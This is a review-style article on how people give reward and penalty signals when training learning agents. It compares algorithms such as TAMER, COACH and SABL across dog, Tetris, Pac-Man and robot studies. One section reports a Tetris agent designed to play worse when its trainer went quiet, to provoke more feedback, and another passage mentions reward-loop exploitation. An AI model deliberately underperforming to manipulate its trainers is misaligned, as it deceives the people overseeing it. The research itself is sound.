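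Every algorithm learned the task when a simulated trainer rewarded entering the house highly and penalised entering the garden or walking backwards. But the human trainers didn't reduce their praise for the early steps any more for reward maximisers than for the other learners. In the first of the three experiments, reward maximisers that could plan ahead got slightly more of this praise than those that learned by trial and error. The overall pattern was similar when the dog made no random moves, and when the learner was a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

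The experiments show what people do by default, but they don't rule out that trainers would eventually adapt, since ten short days may not be enough for people to realise why a dog won't go indoors. Ho and colleagues relate this default behaviour to research on revenge, in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that they had understood the punishment as a message.

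A Tetris experiment supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) told some students that they were teaching an agent and others that they were critiquing a recording of one. In fact, all of them were training a TAMER agent. If feedback were meant as an incentive, there would be little reason to give it to a recording. Among the 57 students whose data were analysed, the two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. For each measure, Knox and colleagues calculated that, given the data, the absence of a difference was more than four times as probable as a difference. Both measures are coarse, however, and the critiquing group might have distributed their praise differently without affecting either one.

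The simplest version of the message hypothesis, in which a signal means only that an action is correct or incorrect, doesn't explain everything either. It predicts the same feedback for the dog's step left in all three of MacGlashan and colleagues' conditions, but the feedback differed. It also predicts that praise for a correct step will stay constant, but Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the praise changes.

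### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on. The earliest is Isbell and colleagues' 2001 work on Cobot, an agent that learned from many users' feedback how to interact in an online chat room.

Ho and colleagues measured the decline in two experiments with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule. In the shorter experiment, 37 people trained a dog for eight days, and it performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh. Their praise for correct steps before the final one fell by about 0.03 a day on a scale from −1 to 1, and was still 0.65 on the eighth day. In the longer experiment, 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise fell by about 0.05 a day, reaching 0.43 on the day after those seven.

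On the last day of the shorter experiment, the dog walked the six-step loop through the garden, and participants gave it an average total of +0.67. After the seven perfect days in the longer experiment, the same loop earned an average of +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Fading had therefore nearly eliminated the net reward for this loop, although other loops may still have earned a positive total.

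One explanation is that trainers respond to the agent's progress, so they have less improvement to praise as the dog gets better. Another is that they get tired. Ho and colleagues' data can't separate the two, because the dog was at its best late in the session, when participants would also have been most tired. Participants had to respond to every step, but a tired or bored one might still have moved the slider less far from the midpoint, where it started.

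Fatigue is a less likely explanation for MacGlashan and colleagues' results. All three groups had watched two runs before they judged the critical step, so tiredness alone is unlikely to have made one group praise the step and the others penalise it. Knox and colleagues also describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people teaching a robot varied what they said to it according to its past performance. Feedback therefore does depend on the agent's policy, and this probably contributes to fading. But neither study measured how much of the decline over a long session is due to this dependence.

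A relapse late in training would better test why praise fell. If trainers praised less because the dog no longer needed it, they should praise more again when the dog recovers from the relapse, whereas tired trainers should still praise little. Ho and colleagues made the dog relapse on day 13 of the longer experiment, but they analyzed praise only for days 2 to 12.

Even if progress explains all of the fading, people reduce their praise less than they would if it matched the advantage. For a dog that always takes the correct step, the advantage of that step is zero, but participants still gave 0.43. A learner that treats feedback as an exact advantage would infer that the dog could still improve.

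Trainers can only adjust to an agent's progress if they notice it. At the end of each day, Ho and colleagues asked participants how able the dog was and how much it had improved. Ratings of ability closely matched the dog's actual probability of choosing correctly, with correlations of 0.95 in the shorter experiment and 0.93 in the longer one. This is encouraging for COACH, which relies on trainers to estimate the policy by watching. Ratings of improvement were less accurate, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, although the correlation was 0.85 in the 2015 analysis of the shorter experiment. Both experiments used a tiny grid on which the dog's mistakes were obvious.

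### More praise than penalty, and some of it early

In work published in 2006 and 2008, Thomaz and Breazeal had people teach a software agent with reward and punishment. The agent used Q-learning and added the person's signals to the reward from its environment. People gave more reward than punishment, and Knox and colleagues later found the same in every condition of their two Tetris experiments.

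The surplus of praise may reflect the agents' behaviour as much as the trainers' habits. An agent that learns makes more good moves as training goes on, so even an impartial trainer would give it more praise than penalties overall. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, where participants judged every possible move once, the average response was −0.03, not significantly different from zero. In the steady condition of the virtual-dog study, trainers typically penalised mediocre steps. People don't seem to avoid penalties when they see enough behaviour that deserves them. Whatever its cause, a surplus of praise encourages positive circuits in learners that add up future feedback.

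Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people appeared to use rewards to guide what the agent should do next. For example, a trainer might give +20 to encourage the dog as it turns towards the correct tile, just after it has stepped the wrong way. An algorithm that assigns feedback to the latest completed action will reward the wrong step, and correcting for the trainer's reaction time makes this worse.

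People might use rewards like this because the experiment gives them no better way to teach. Knox and colleagues describe a study by Kaochar and colleagues in which teachers could also demonstrate a task, teach concepts by example and test the agent. No teacher relied on feedback alone. Teachers used feedback in 82% of cases, almost always after some other kind of teaching, and 58% of those who used it gave it only after testing the agent. This suggests that people prefer to explain a task first and then use feedback to comment on the result. In most experiments on evaluative feedback, they have to do both with the same two buttons.

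### How the agent's behaviour changes the feedback

If trainers respond to what an agent does, the agent might get more feedback by changing its behavior. Knox and colleagues tried this with a Tetris agent designed to play worse when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. They expected the worse play to draw more feedback, much as a child can get attention by misbehaving.

The agent kept a running measure of how often the trainer had responded, weighted heavily toward the last few moves. If a trainer who had responded to every move skipped one, the measure dropped from 1 to 0.2, and a second skip lowered it to 0.04. A single new response raised it to about 0.8. The agent ranked its moves by the feedback it predicted. It then chose at random among the best, the second best, one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. The lower the measure, the more likely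 it was to choose a bad move.

Thirty students trained this agent, nineteen trained an ordinary TAMER agent, and another thirty trained an agent that made bad moves on a schedule copied from somebody else's session. This last group separates the effect of seeing bad moves from the effect of seeing them in response to one's own lack of feedback.

Across all the students, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and both misbehaving agents learned to play significantly worse than the ordinary one. Knox and colleagues then looked only at students whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, reasoning that misbehaviour isn't noticeable in an agent that plays badly anyway. Among these, the ten whose agent responded to their silence gave more feedback than the sixteen with the ordinary agent, though the difference was only marginally significant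 (p < 0.1). Selecting students by how well their training turned out also makes the groups harder to compare. The data therefore only weakly support the paper's conclusion that misbehaviour increases feedback. The evidence that misbehaviour harms learning is stronger, though Knox and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the bad moves were uninformative or because the trainers had become frustrated.

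In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tried giving trainers more information. They analysed data from 51 people who trained a Tetris agent over the internet, as often as they liked, for up to a week. Sixteen used the ordinary display. Another sixteen also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining nineteen saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, which depended on how closely the situation resembled earlier ones in which the trainer had given feedback.

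| Display | Moves trained, compared with the ordinary display | Feedback signals, compared with the ordinary display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 565% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 274% more (p = 0.076) | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to give significantly more feedback. With the uncertainty chart, feedback also declined much more slowly during training. This suggests that the decline depends partly on whether trainers can see that their feedback is still useful, not just on how long they have been training.

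Trainers who saw the agent's score gave only about 40% as much feedback per move as those with the ordinary display, while trainers who saw its uncertainty gave about 30% more. These figures come from dividing each group's increase in feedback by its increase in moves. The trainers who saw the score kept watching for much longer but let more moves pass without feedback.

More feedback didn't reliably make agents play better. Agents in the uncertainty group had the lowest average score and those in the score group had the highest, but neither group differed significantly from the ordinary one. Li and colleagues suggest that people try to improve whatever number they see. Any feedback, positive or negative, lowered the agent's displayed uncertainty in similar situations, so a trainer could improve the chart without teaching the agent to play better. As evidence, they report that trainers in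 the uncertainty group gave feedback across a wider range of board positions, including many with a tall heap in the middle that probably taught the agent little. This plausibly explains the difference in scores, if the difference is real.

### Feedback on request

In the dog experiments, participants had to respond after every step, while the Tetris trainers pressed a key whenever they wanted to. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared these two arrangements directly. Participants in virtual reality judged how a robot moved around them. The system requested feedback from one group, while the other group decided when to give it.

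Coroiu and colleagues then examined how well the feedback matched two measures of safety: a questionnaire on how safe people had felt, and the inverse of the time to collision, which rises as a crash gets closer. The feedback that people volunteered reflected their sense of safety better than the feedback that the system requested.

This is probably because people speak up when something bothers them, so the timing of their feedback is itself informative. A system that chooses when to ask loses this information and may ask when little is happening. But with volunteered feedback, the agent has to interpret silence, which could mean approval, indifference or a trainer who has looked away. The comparison also concerns how well feedback reflects what people felt, not how well a robot learns from it.

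Researchers have paid little attention to this choice. In the 20 publications that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, the most common measure of people's feedback was its amount, and they cite only one that evaluated its timing. This choice also affects how to interpret the dog experiments. Participants who must respond to every step will rate steps they might otherwise have ignored, so the −18.3 for the steady dog shows what people thought of its detour when asked, but not whether they would have objected unprompted.

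## Should praise fade as the agent improves?

People who train the same dog for several days praise it less as it gets better. Whether praise should fade this way depends on how the learning algorithm handles a smaller signal or no signal.

The case for fading praise follows from the definition of the advantage. Suppose a state offers two actions, a good one with a Q of 1 and a bad one with a Q of 0. If the agent takes the good action with probability p, the state's value V is p. The advantage is then 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one.

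| Probability of the good action | V | Advantage of the good action | Advantage of the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 |

A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage therefore cuts praise for the good action to a fiftieth of its original size by the point where the agent chooses that action 99% of the time. This is the strategy of diminishing returns. Over the same period, the penalty for the bad action nearly doubles. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that once the policy is optimal, such feedback is always zero or negative, so the trainer responds only to mistakes.

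### What the trainer gains

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that diminishing returns reduce the trainer's work and remove the need for separate training and execution phases. The trainer gives feedback less often while the agent carries on with the task, and can step in again if something goes wrong.

In the TurtleBot sessions, the trainer faded the praise for whatever the robot already did well and concentrated on what still needed work. With COACH, the robot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. But no trainer kept praising at full strength for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the fading contributed.

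TAMER shares the second benefit with COACH. It makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result. Most of their Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent's play any further, and the agents kept playing with the policy they had. A trainer can therefore stop giving feedback without making a TAMER agent worse. Problems arise when the trainer continues to give feedback but praises more weakly.

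### When weaker praise teaches the wrong thing

Suppose TAMER predicts +3 for an action and the trainer, who now takes the action for granted, gives +1. The prediction error is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the prediction falls to 2.6, even though the trainer approved of the action.

Knox and Stone had expected trainers' standards to rise, and recommended learning methods that could follow this "moving target". But following it causes the problem here, because the predicted praise falls with the actual praise even though the action is as good as before.

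Whether the agent's behaviour changes depends on its predictions for the other actions. If the next best action has a prediction of 2, the fourth +1 in a row lowers the praised action's prediction to about 1.8, and the agent switches. If all the other predictions are below 1, the praised action keeps the highest prediction however long the trainer continues to give +1.

In an early version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues describe a TurtleBot robot that switched in this way. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and used many rapid presses to reward it for staying still, which added up to a large signal. The trainer then showed it the cylinder alone and rewarded it for moving forward. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it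 a single, weaker reward for staying, it moved forward.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain that the small reward had pulled the prediction for staying below the prediction for moving. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive signal strengthens the action it refers to. The researchers also found that a robot trained with TAMER tended to forget earlier behaviour when it learned something new. In a task of going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, training with the cylinder spoiled some of what the robot had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course.

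The trainer was a co-author, the results were qualitative, and the researchers designed the ball-and-cylinder scenario to demonstrate the problem. The mechanism follows directly from TAMER's update rule, so there is little reason to doubt that it occurs. But the demonstration can't show how often an ordinary trainer would run into it.

Fading praise does much less damage when the trainer has only a +1 button and presses it less often, because TAMER ignores periods without feedback and each remaining press still moves its prediction towards 1. On the TurtleBot, however, fewer presses in quick succession also lowered the feedback value.

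### What happens if praise never fades?

COACH can learn from faded praise but doesn't require it, because its convergence condition allows any offset that is the same for every action in a state. In the two-action example, a trainer could give +1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one throughout training. This feedback equals the advantage plus an offset of V.

The update rule shows why this makes no difference on average. The agent takes the good action with probability p, which changes that action's preference by α(1 − p) times the feedback. It takes the bad action with probability 1 − p, which changes the same preference by −αp times the feedback. The average change is therefore

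αp(1 − p)(f_good − f_bad),

where f_good and f_bad are the feedback for the two actions. Only the gap between them matters. It is 1 for the constant feedback, and it is also 1 in every row of the table.

The two trainers do differ in when the agent learns. At p = 0.9, all of the change under constant praise comes from steps where the agent does the right thing. With advantage feedback, 90% of the change comes from the one step in ten where the agent lapses and the trainer penalises it heavily. Fading therefore saves effort only if the trainer can ignore the good steps and still catch the bad ones. If the trainer lets praise shrink to 0.01 but gives no feedback on lapses, the gap between the feedback for good and bad steps also shrinks to 0.01, and the agent learns at a hundredth of the speed.

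Adding the same amount to the feedback for both actions does no harm on average, but it can in a short session. A trainer who gives +2 for the good action and +1 for the bad one also meets the condition, yet every bad step makes the bad action more likely. The agent recovers only because good steps raise the good action's probability by more. If it begins with several bad steps, it can keep choosing the bad action for a while. Feedback centred on the agent's usual behaviour avoids this, which is a better reason to use the advantage than convergence alone.

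Constant praise suits TAMER, because its prediction of the human's feedback settles at the level of that praise. Advise treats feedback as votes on whether an action is right, and gains little from constant praise after the first few votes. Q-learning is most at risk, because it can learn to repeat a loop of actions that earns net positive reward (a "positive circuit") instead of finishing the task.

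### What silence means once the praise has gone

If praise fades far enough, the trainer stops responding to good actions. COACH treats this silence as feedback of zero, an estimate that the action was about as good as the agent's usual behaviour. It multiplies its update by the feedback, so a zero leaves the policy unchanged. TAMER also makes no update, because it treats silence as missing data. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH's interpretation of zero helps to prevent forgetting, since an agent that has learned the task gets zeros for doing it properly.

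When the trainer stays silent, neither algorithm infers anything about which action is right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that this wastes information. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and almost never punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If the trainer only punished, the dog could infer from silence that it did something right.

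Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), describes the trainer's habit with two numbers. One, μ+, is the probability that the trainer stays silent after judging an action correct. The other, μ−, is the probability of silence after judging it incorrect. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− if the action was correct, and

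εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− if it was incorrect.

A trainer who mostly uses rewards might have μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then has a probability of 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one. If the virtual dog's four steps are equally likely to be right and the trainer stays silent after it steps up, the probability that up is correct falls from 0.25 to 0.07. With a trainer who mostly punishes (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1), that probability rises to 0.60. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence doesn't change SABL's estimate, which stays at 0.25.

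Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so I-SABL, an extension of the algorithm, infers them during training. If explicit feedback has already established the correct action in some situations, the algorithm can measure how often the trainer stayed silent after that action and after others, then use those rates to interpret silence in other situations.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with volunteers, some of them recruited from dog-training groups. Each volunteer taught a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at twelve points around the screen. In the first study, 71 people completed at least one session. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that averaged the feedback and ignored silence, and 19% for one that included silence in the average as zero. Loftin and colleagues had set SABL to ignore silence too, so its lead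 isn't evidence that interpreting silence helps. Part of the lead may come from SABL's use of only the last signal on each trial, which let trainers correct a mistake.

In the second study, which 26 people completed, I-SABL learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than SABL, but the two did not differ detectably in how fast they got half or three quarters of it right. This is plausible because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what the trainer means by giving none.

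Fading praise is a problem for this approach because both algorithms assume the trainer's habit stays the same. A trainer who starts by rewarding every correct step and ends by rewarding none moves from a low μ+ to a high one. If SABL keeps the reward-focused settings from the example above, each reward multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 9, and each silence divides them by about 4.6. Fifteen silences are enough to cancel ten rewards, and the agent abandons an action the trainer was content with. I-SABL's estimates would reflect some of the change, but it fits one pair of numbers to the whole session.

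Few volunteers changed their habits in this way. They began by rewarding most correct actions in 216 sessions, but responded to most correct actions with silence in the second half of only five of these. However, a session ended as soon as the volunteer was satisfied, which left little time for praise to fade after the dog had mastered the task. Volunteers also had just one level of reward, so they couldn't make it smaller. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a future version could model changes of strategy explicitly.

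### Telling trainers what silence will mean

The designer could tell the trainer how the agent will interpret silence, instead of inferring what the trainer means by it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this with 26 people, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and marked individual moves as correct or bad. On average, they gave no feedback on 30% of the moves.

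The teachers first judged videos from two game boards without instructions about silence. Cederborg and colleagues then told half of them to assume that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one. They told the other half to assume that silence meant the move could have been better, and to press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored so that they looked new. The researchers gave the resulting data to an agent that combined Advise with Q-learning, and averaged its score over 1,000 games of learning.

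| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher that knows one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence means good is close to asking them to fade their praise, since they had to withhold it from moves that were merely reasonable. This instruction lowered the score on both boards. The instructed sessions always came second, so people may have been more tired, but tiredness can't fully explain the drop because the other half of the teachers barely got worse. However, each half had only 13 teachers. Cederborg and colleagues ran 30 learning episodes with each teacher's data and counted every episode as a separate sample, so their narrow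 margins of error reflect little of the variation between teachers.

Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" gave the best results, even with data from teachers who had assumed it would count as "bad". They attribute this to the quality of the recorded moves, so it need not mean that people generally intend silence as approval. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, which almost always get Pac-Man killed. When they labelled every recorded move "good" without consulting any teacher, the agent did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad".

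By the same explanation, reading silence as approval would work better late in training, when most of an agent's actions are good anyway, and would work poorly early on. The teachers in this experiment never saw an agent improve, so their silences weren't a result of fading praise.

### Fading the trainer's influence instead

An engineer can also leave the praise as it is and reduce its effect on the agent. This makes sense if the agent also has a programmed reward to learn from. As in Tetris, TAMER agents typically learn faster than agents with a programmed reward but end up performing worse. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, combined human and programmed rewards in a method called TAMER+RL.

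The trainer first trains a TAMER agent, which produces a model Ĥ(s,a) of the trainer's feedback. A second agent then learns from the programmed reward with help from this model. A number β sets how much weight the model gets. Knox and Stone compared four ways of using it:

- Reward shaping adds βĤ to the programmed reward.
- Q augmentation adds βĤ to the Q-values, both when the agent chooses an action and when it learns.
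- Action biasing adds βĤ to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing lets the trainer's model choose the action with probability β, and otherwise leaves the choice to the agent.

In all of these except Q augmentation, β shrinks by a fixed factor after every episode, which is known as annealing. Suppose the dog's Q-values are 1.5 for stepping up and 2 for stepping right, while the trainer's model predicts +1 for up and −1 for right. Under action biasing with β = 1, the totals are 2.5 for up and 1 for right, so the dog steps up. If β shrinks by 2% per episode and the Q-values stay the same, β drops below 0.25 after 69 episodes, and the dog steps right. The model's predictions are the same as before, but they no longer outweigh what the agent has learned from the reward.

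Knox and Stone tested the methods on two standard simulated problems: driving an underpowered car out of a valley and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They required each combination to beat both the TAMER agent and an agent that used only the programmed reward, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end. Action biasing and control sharing met all the criteria on both problems. Q augmentation met them only on the pole problem, where it still did significantly worse than the other two. Reward shaping, the method researchers suggest most often, made no significant difference on the pole problem, even with the best β Knox and Stone tried.

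Knox and Stone conclude that the trainer's model should influence what the agent does but not the values it learns. This fits how the methods work. Under action biasing, the dog tries the steps the trainer liked, but its Q-values still record what those steps earned. Under reward shaping, the praise changes the Q-values themselves, and the agent has to unlearn it as β shrinks. The evidence covers only two simple problems, with models from two trainers for the car and one model, trained by an author, for the pole.

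A fixed schedule doesn't adjust if a trainer returns later. Knox and Stone therefore built a second version in which the trainer can step in at any time. The agent keeps a decaying record of the situations in which it was recently trained, and β is high in similar situations and low elsewhere. If the trainer stays away, β falls towards zero everywhere. Agents using action biasing or control sharing earned more reward than agents that learned from the programmed reward alone. However, an author did all the training, and three runs per condition were too few for a test of significance.

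In this version, a TAMER+RL agent gradually returns to whatever behaviour the programmed reward favours once the trainer stops giving feedback, whereas a COACH agent keeps the behaviour it had at that point. A TAMER+RL trainer who wants something different therefore has to keep returning to give feedback.

### What fading assumes about the trainer and the agent

A trainer who uses diminishing returns must judge how reliably the agent takes each action, and stopping praise too early can leave the agent likely to fail a task with many steps. On the nine-step safe route, a dog that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each tile looks well trained, but it completes the route without an error only 39% of the time. If it learns with COACH and samples its actions from its policy, it will stay at that level once the trainer stops giving feedback. At 99% per tile, it would succeed 91% of the time.

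The trainer also has to fade the praise separately for each part of the task. A dog may have mastered the first corner and still be guessing at the second. If the trainer praises everything less because the dog is doing well overall, the dog will learn the second corner more slowly.

The learner has to treat a small positive signal as approval, not as a lower rating. If the interface offers only fixed signals, as in Deep COACH, the trainer can fade the praise by giving +1 for one good step in ten, which averages 0.1 per good step.

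Finally, a behaviour lasts without further feedback only if nothing else changes it. When the agent learns with a table, feedback about one tile doesn't change the others. But in a neural network, or with the image features that the TurtleBot used, many situations share the same parameters, so a correction in one situation can weaken a behaviour elsewhere that the trainer stopped praising long ago. The trainer would then have to notice and start praising that behaviour again.

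## What does the size of a reward or penalty tell the agent?

A trainer who fades praise changes its size gradually during training. With differential feedback, the trainer also varies the size from one action to the next, according to how much the behaviour improves or worsens. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that differential feedback highlights the most important behaviours and conveys how urgently the agent should learn them.

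In the forty-tile grid, once the dog has learned the shortest safe route, a two-step detour lowers its return by about 0.09, while walking straight across the forbidden tiles lowers it by about 5.8. A trainer with only a −1 button has to penalise both mistakes equally, but a trainer with a slider could penalise the step onto the forbidden tiles about sixty times as heavily. Whether the agent learns anything from that difference depends on its algorithm.

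### What each learner does with size

An agent that maximises reward adds up the signals it expects, f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … If the trainer multiplies every signal by the same positive constant c, the total for each course of action is multiplied by c, so the best one is still the best. Q-learning also ranks the same action highest throughout learning if all its entries start at zero, because after each update every entry is c times what it would have been without the scaling.

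The relative sizes do matter, because this kind of agent weighs one signal against another. On the grid, raising the penalty for a forbidden tile from 1 to 10 would not change the best route. But if the penalty fell below about 0.016, the dog would do better to walk across all six forbidden tiles, because the benefit of arriving two steps sooner would outweigh the penalties.

TAMER only compares its predictions for actions in the same state. If it stores a separate prediction for each state and action in a table, a trainer can give larger rewards on one tile than on another without affecting its choices. Within a single tile, though, the scale has to be consistent. If the trainer gives +4 for the second-best step on an enthusiastic day and +1 for the best step on a tired one, TAMER will choose the second-best step. When TAMER uses a neural network or shared features, the scale also has to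 be consistent across similar states.

In COACH, larger feedback acts like a higher learning rate. In the earlier example, +1 raised an untrained dog's probability of stepping up from 0.25 to 0.26. A single +50, the maximum on MacGlashan and colleagues' slider, would raise it to 0.80. If the trainer gave that +50 by mistake, giving −50 the next time the dog steps up would lower the probability only to 0.68, because COACH changes the agent's preference for an action less when the agent already takes that action often. A slider with a wide range therefore needs a small learning rate.

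Advise counts votes and discards size, so +50 is one vote, just like +1.

| Learner, with a table starting at zero | All feedback 10 times as large | Feedback 10 times as large on one tile only |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Same behaviour | May change the best route |
| TAMER | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| COACH | Same as 10 times the learning rate | Learns faster on that tile |
| Advise | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |

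### Buttons and repeated presses

A slider lets the trainer choose a number directly. Buttons have a few fixed values, such as the +1, +4 and −1 on MacGlashan and colleagues' robot controller, so the trainer has to press them repeatedly to build up a larger signal.

The +4 button also reached further back in time than the +1 button. Real-time COACH keeps more than one eligibility trace, and the button pressed determined which one it used. The trace for +1 and −1 decayed by 5% per decision, so a decision kept 21% of its weight after one second, or about 30 decisions. The trace for +4 decayed by 0.01% per decision, so a decision kept 97% of its weight after ten seconds.

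The trainer used this in a method called lure training. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to a cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived, which reinforced turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The +4 meant roughly "everything you just did was right", so the result isn't evidence that a larger signal alone would have worked.

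Many experiments have used only two feedback values. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) gave trainers one key for +1 and another for −1. They told the trainers that pressing faster made the feedback stronger, but didn't tell them what numbers the keys stood for.

When software adds up a trainer's presses, pressing speed affects the size of the reward or penalty, whether or not the trainer intends it. In Knox and Stone's grid task, each step lasted about 800 milliseconds, so someone who taps five times a second can give four presses per step. Their approval then counts four times as much as that of someone who taps once per step, even if both think equally well of the step. A trainer may also press more slowly because they are tired.

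The effect of repeated presses also depends on whether the software adds them up before the agent learns from them. Suppose a trainer presses +1 three times for one action, and TAMER's prediction starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. If the software adds up the presses first, TAMER receives a single label of 3, and its prediction rises to 0.6. If the software passes them on separately, the prediction rises to 0.49 and can never exceed 1. For COACH, the two arrangements are almost equivalent, because its update is proportional to the feedback. Advise is supposed to ignore the size of feedback, but it would count three separate presses as three votes and so treat emphasis as certainty.

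### Ratings from 0 to 10

A finer scale is useful only if people use it consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, compared a scale from 0 to 10 with a choice between "good" and "bad". Ninety people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a robot arm that was trying to reach and press a green button, with half using each method. Each person judged 200 three-second clips of single actions. Without telling them, Yu and colleagues made the second hundred clips identical to the first to measure how often people agreed with themselves.

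| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Agreement | Agreement if all ratings were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

People rarely gave the same number twice, but if differences of up to 2 count as agreement, they were as consistent with the scale as with two buttons. That allowance is generous, but it doesn't account for the result, because random numbers would still agree less often than random button presses. The scale also took hardly any longer, with sessions of about 30 minutes in both groups.

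The average rating also shifted noticeably between the two halves for 74 of the 90 participants, and it rose for 48 of them. The overall pattern of feedback changed significantly for 27 of the 45 people who used numbers, compared with 15 of the 45 who used buttons. The robot behaved identically in both halves, so changes in a trainer's feedback don't always reflect changes in the agent.

People also used the numbers differently from each other, so a 6 may be faint praise from one person and a complaint from another. On average, a participant's numbers differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the same group, compared with 58% for the buttons.

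Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics) to correct for this. It learns what counts as a good or bad rating for each person, in the following steps:

1. It splits the first 20 ratings into a positive and a negative group, depending on whether they are above the person's average.
2. It adds each new rating to whichever group makes the two groups differ most. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the ratings in one group to turn it into the other.
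3. It gives the rating a weight. Ratings on the far side of their group's average, away from the other group, get a weight above 1, and those on the near side get a weight below 1.
4. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive one.

The agent then learns from the sign multiplied by the weight. Suppose someone gives 9 when the arm moves towards the button and 6 when it moves away. Subtracting 5, the midpoint of the scale, would turn these into +4 and +1. TAMER would then rank moving away above any action it had no feedback on, because untried actions start at 0. STEADY would instead put the 6s in the negative group.

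Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14. The average return of agents trained with STEADY was 4.22 higher than that of agents trained with good-or-bad feedback, 5.12 higher than with the raw numbers minus 5, and 4.99 higher than when every number above 5 was treated as good and the rest as bad. All three differences were statistically significant.

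The raw numbers worked no better than two buttons, and finer feedback helped only after rescaling. Even then, it's unclear whether the size of the ratings helped. STEADY changes both the sign and the weight of a rating, and Yu and colleagues didn't test it with the signs alone, so better signs might account for most of the gain. People also rated recorded clips, not a robot that was learning from their feedback.

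### Keeping only the order

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) dealt with drifting ratings by discarding most of the information about their size. They used recordings from an earlier study in which 50 people gave continuous feedback from −1 to 1 while agents learned three video games. Similar-looking behaviour often got very different feedback at different times, which Ji and Chen attribute to rising expectations. Delays and lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

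The method assumes that a person's standards barely change within five seconds. It compares every pair in a set of ten consecutive ratings, 45 pairs in all, and records which behaviour the person rated higher. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the whole range, it records a tie. A reward model learns from these comparisons and continues to train the agent after the person has left.

This worked better than fitting a model to the ratings themselves in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game. Ji and Chen then had all 50 people's reward models vote on each comparison, which gave the best results throughout and beat a reward function designed by experts in two games. Voting pools information from many people, so these results don't show what a single trainer could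 achieve.

Other researchers still train agents on ratings. Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns, but the paper's method, R4, still learned significantly faster in both test domains. The participants generally didn't find rating difficult. It is less clear how many levels a rating scale should have. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found three levels more consistent than two or four on a drawer-opening task, but its raters were AI models, and people might differ.

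### How much weight should the feedback get?

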